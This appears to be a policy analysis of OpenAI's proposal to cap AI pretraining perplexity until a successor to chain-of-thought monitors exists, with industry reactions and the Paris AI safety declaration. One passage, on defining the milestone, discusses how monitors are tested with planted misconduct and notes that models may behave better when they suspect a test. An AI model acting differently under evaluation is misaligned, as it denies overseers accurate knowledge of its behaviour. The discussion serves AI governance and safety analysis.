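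An average can also hide an important mistake. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. Suppose a model gives 99 of the 100 tokens in an answer a probability of 99.9%, but gives only 10% to the one token that decides whether the answer is right. Its log-perplexity is about 0.02, which is excellent, but it will probably get the answer wrong.

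thezvi questions whether lower log-perplexity caused the jump in mathematical ability. The two clearly go together, but OpenAI was improving many things at once. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. This makes it very hard to turn a score into an estimate of expected harm, as a risk threshold would require. Pachocki could fairly answer that unpredictability is his reason for wanting a general limit.

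The same drop in score may also mean more at lower scores. No model can reach 0, because some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how low the score can go. If the floor were 0.6 (an invented figure), GPT-3.5 would have had 0.39 of avoidable loss, and the step to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of it. A step of the same size from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what was left. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit that was slightly too loose could allow a much more capable model.

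Stein-Perlman's more basic objection is that if companies stop training stronger models but continue their research, they'll accumulate better algorithms to use when the limit lifts. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, companies could get nine times as much from the same computers after a two-year halt. They could then make a sudden jump in capability just when people needed time to adjust. He adds that American companies would probably abandon the halt if China stole the accumulated research. He prefers limits on compute, or a compulsory delay before companies use new models.

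Limits on compute would slow research as well as training, since researchers need computers for their experiments. But these limits have the weakness Tenobrus described, so the two measures might work better together. Davidmanheim would go further and stop all training until there are agreed rules.

### How others responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to Reuters. He also said that discussing perplexity could help companies meet their promises under the White House accord.

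Microsoft responded with a score of 0.819 for a model called MAI-2 Base, after OpenAI let it run the same test. That is close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two are directly comparable because both companies divide text in the same way. Suleyman acknowledged that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data was a special case, but the exchange shows that two developers can make this comparison if they want to.

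Microsoft would also give up less than OpenAI. If the limit were 0.7, Microsoft could improve by another 0.12, while OpenAI, which already has a model at about 0.76, could improve by no more than 0.06. A common limit would let slower companies catch up with the leader, which should make it attractive to them. It also makes OpenAI's proposal look more like a real concession, unless OpenAI believes that a competitor is further ahead.

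Anthropic had published no comparable figures by early December. It had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi explains that securities law restricted what it could say until 14 December. A new number could also lead to lawsuits from investors asking why it wasn't in the sale documents. According to those documents, Amodei's call to pace the frontier doesn't describe Anthropic's own plans for developing or releasing models. thezvi reports that Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, and criticises it for not naming a specific alternative.

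Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have answered the proposal publicly. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found that neither the essay nor TechCrunch's report mentioned any other developer agreeing to it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* doubted that developers of open-weight models would accept a cap.

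People in civil society mostly welcomed the data, even if they disagreed about the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and base limits on, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contained similar scores, though he had no inside information. He argued that such scores couldn't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI could publish its own.

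thezvi thinks companies should publish their scores even if nobody can compare them across companies yet, because the trend within each company is already informative. This is a reasonable first step. It wouldn't create a common limit, but it would show outsiders whether each developer was speeding up.

### Who would set the limit and judge the milestone?

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal doesn't settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. He leaves both questions to future discussion.

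The milestone may be harder to define than the limit. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean almost any new monitoring tool, so developers would need to say how well it has to work. They might plant examples of misconduct and count how many the tool catches. But even if it caught 300 out of 300, it could still miss about 1% of such cases. The planted examples might also be easier to catch than real misconduct, especially if models behave better when they suspect a test. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it's safe to resume.

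Companies would also be poor judges of whether they had reached the milestone. Under most safety rules, each company has a reason to expose a rival that breaks them. But if all the leading companies were waiting at the same limit, they would all benefit from deciding that a mediocre monitor was good enough. This is a good reason not to let the planned Standards Authority decide unless people from outside the industry control the vote. Governments could also set a limit with much less competition-law risk than a private agreement would carry.

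In September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, suggested exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that on the same day President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. An institution without the United States could still define a limit and a milestone, but it couldn't enforce them on most of the leading developers.

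### The Paris call

Two weeks before Pachocki's essay, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 participants, some in person and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) says these countries and organisations signed on 9 November:

| Group | Signatories |
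|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri |

The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. It would build on the work of an international network of government testing bodies and focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

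Developers also agreed to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified independent experts test the models, and to have ways of shutting them down. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The repository could be the part of the declaration most useful for setting common thresholds. If companies reported results in the same format, outsiders could see how differently the companies measure the same danger. The format could include a per-byte prediction score, and one of the government testing bodies could hold the secret text used to calculate it. But the declaration doesn't specify what result should make a company stop.

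Independent testing is less new to some signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere had already signed the European code, which normally requires outside evaluation. Under the code, the full results go to the EU's AI Office, while the Paris call would make at least some of them public.

Four civil society organisations signed alongside the companies, giving civil society a more visible role than it had in the Seoul commitments. Cohere signed the same text as SaferAI, which had ranked Cohere's framework last, and as two of the American companies that Cohere's chief executive had accused of forming a cartel. The involvement of smaller companies and several governments may have helped. Signing still gives a group no formal say in what the framework will require.

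The American and Chinese governments didn't sign the Paris declaration, and neither did Google or Meta, BetaKit reports. xAI didn't sign either. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had included Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, yet the French presidency said the Paris declaration was the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. Several of the Paris signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, don't compete with the leading developers.

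Britain, Japan and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan among the countries that endorsed the text, but the other lists omit it. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reports no official EU representative among the participants, although the EU has stronger legal powers over these companies than any other government that supports common rules.

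The declaration isn't binding, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News he agreed with everything in the text but that the declaration wouldn't work without regulators to follow it up.

Countries outside the two leading AI powers could enforce limits through access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members could together admit only companies that submit to testing before release and to independent audits. Google and Meta would then have a commercial reason to comply whether or not Washington agreed. But the countries would first need to agree on the same requirements,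 and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.
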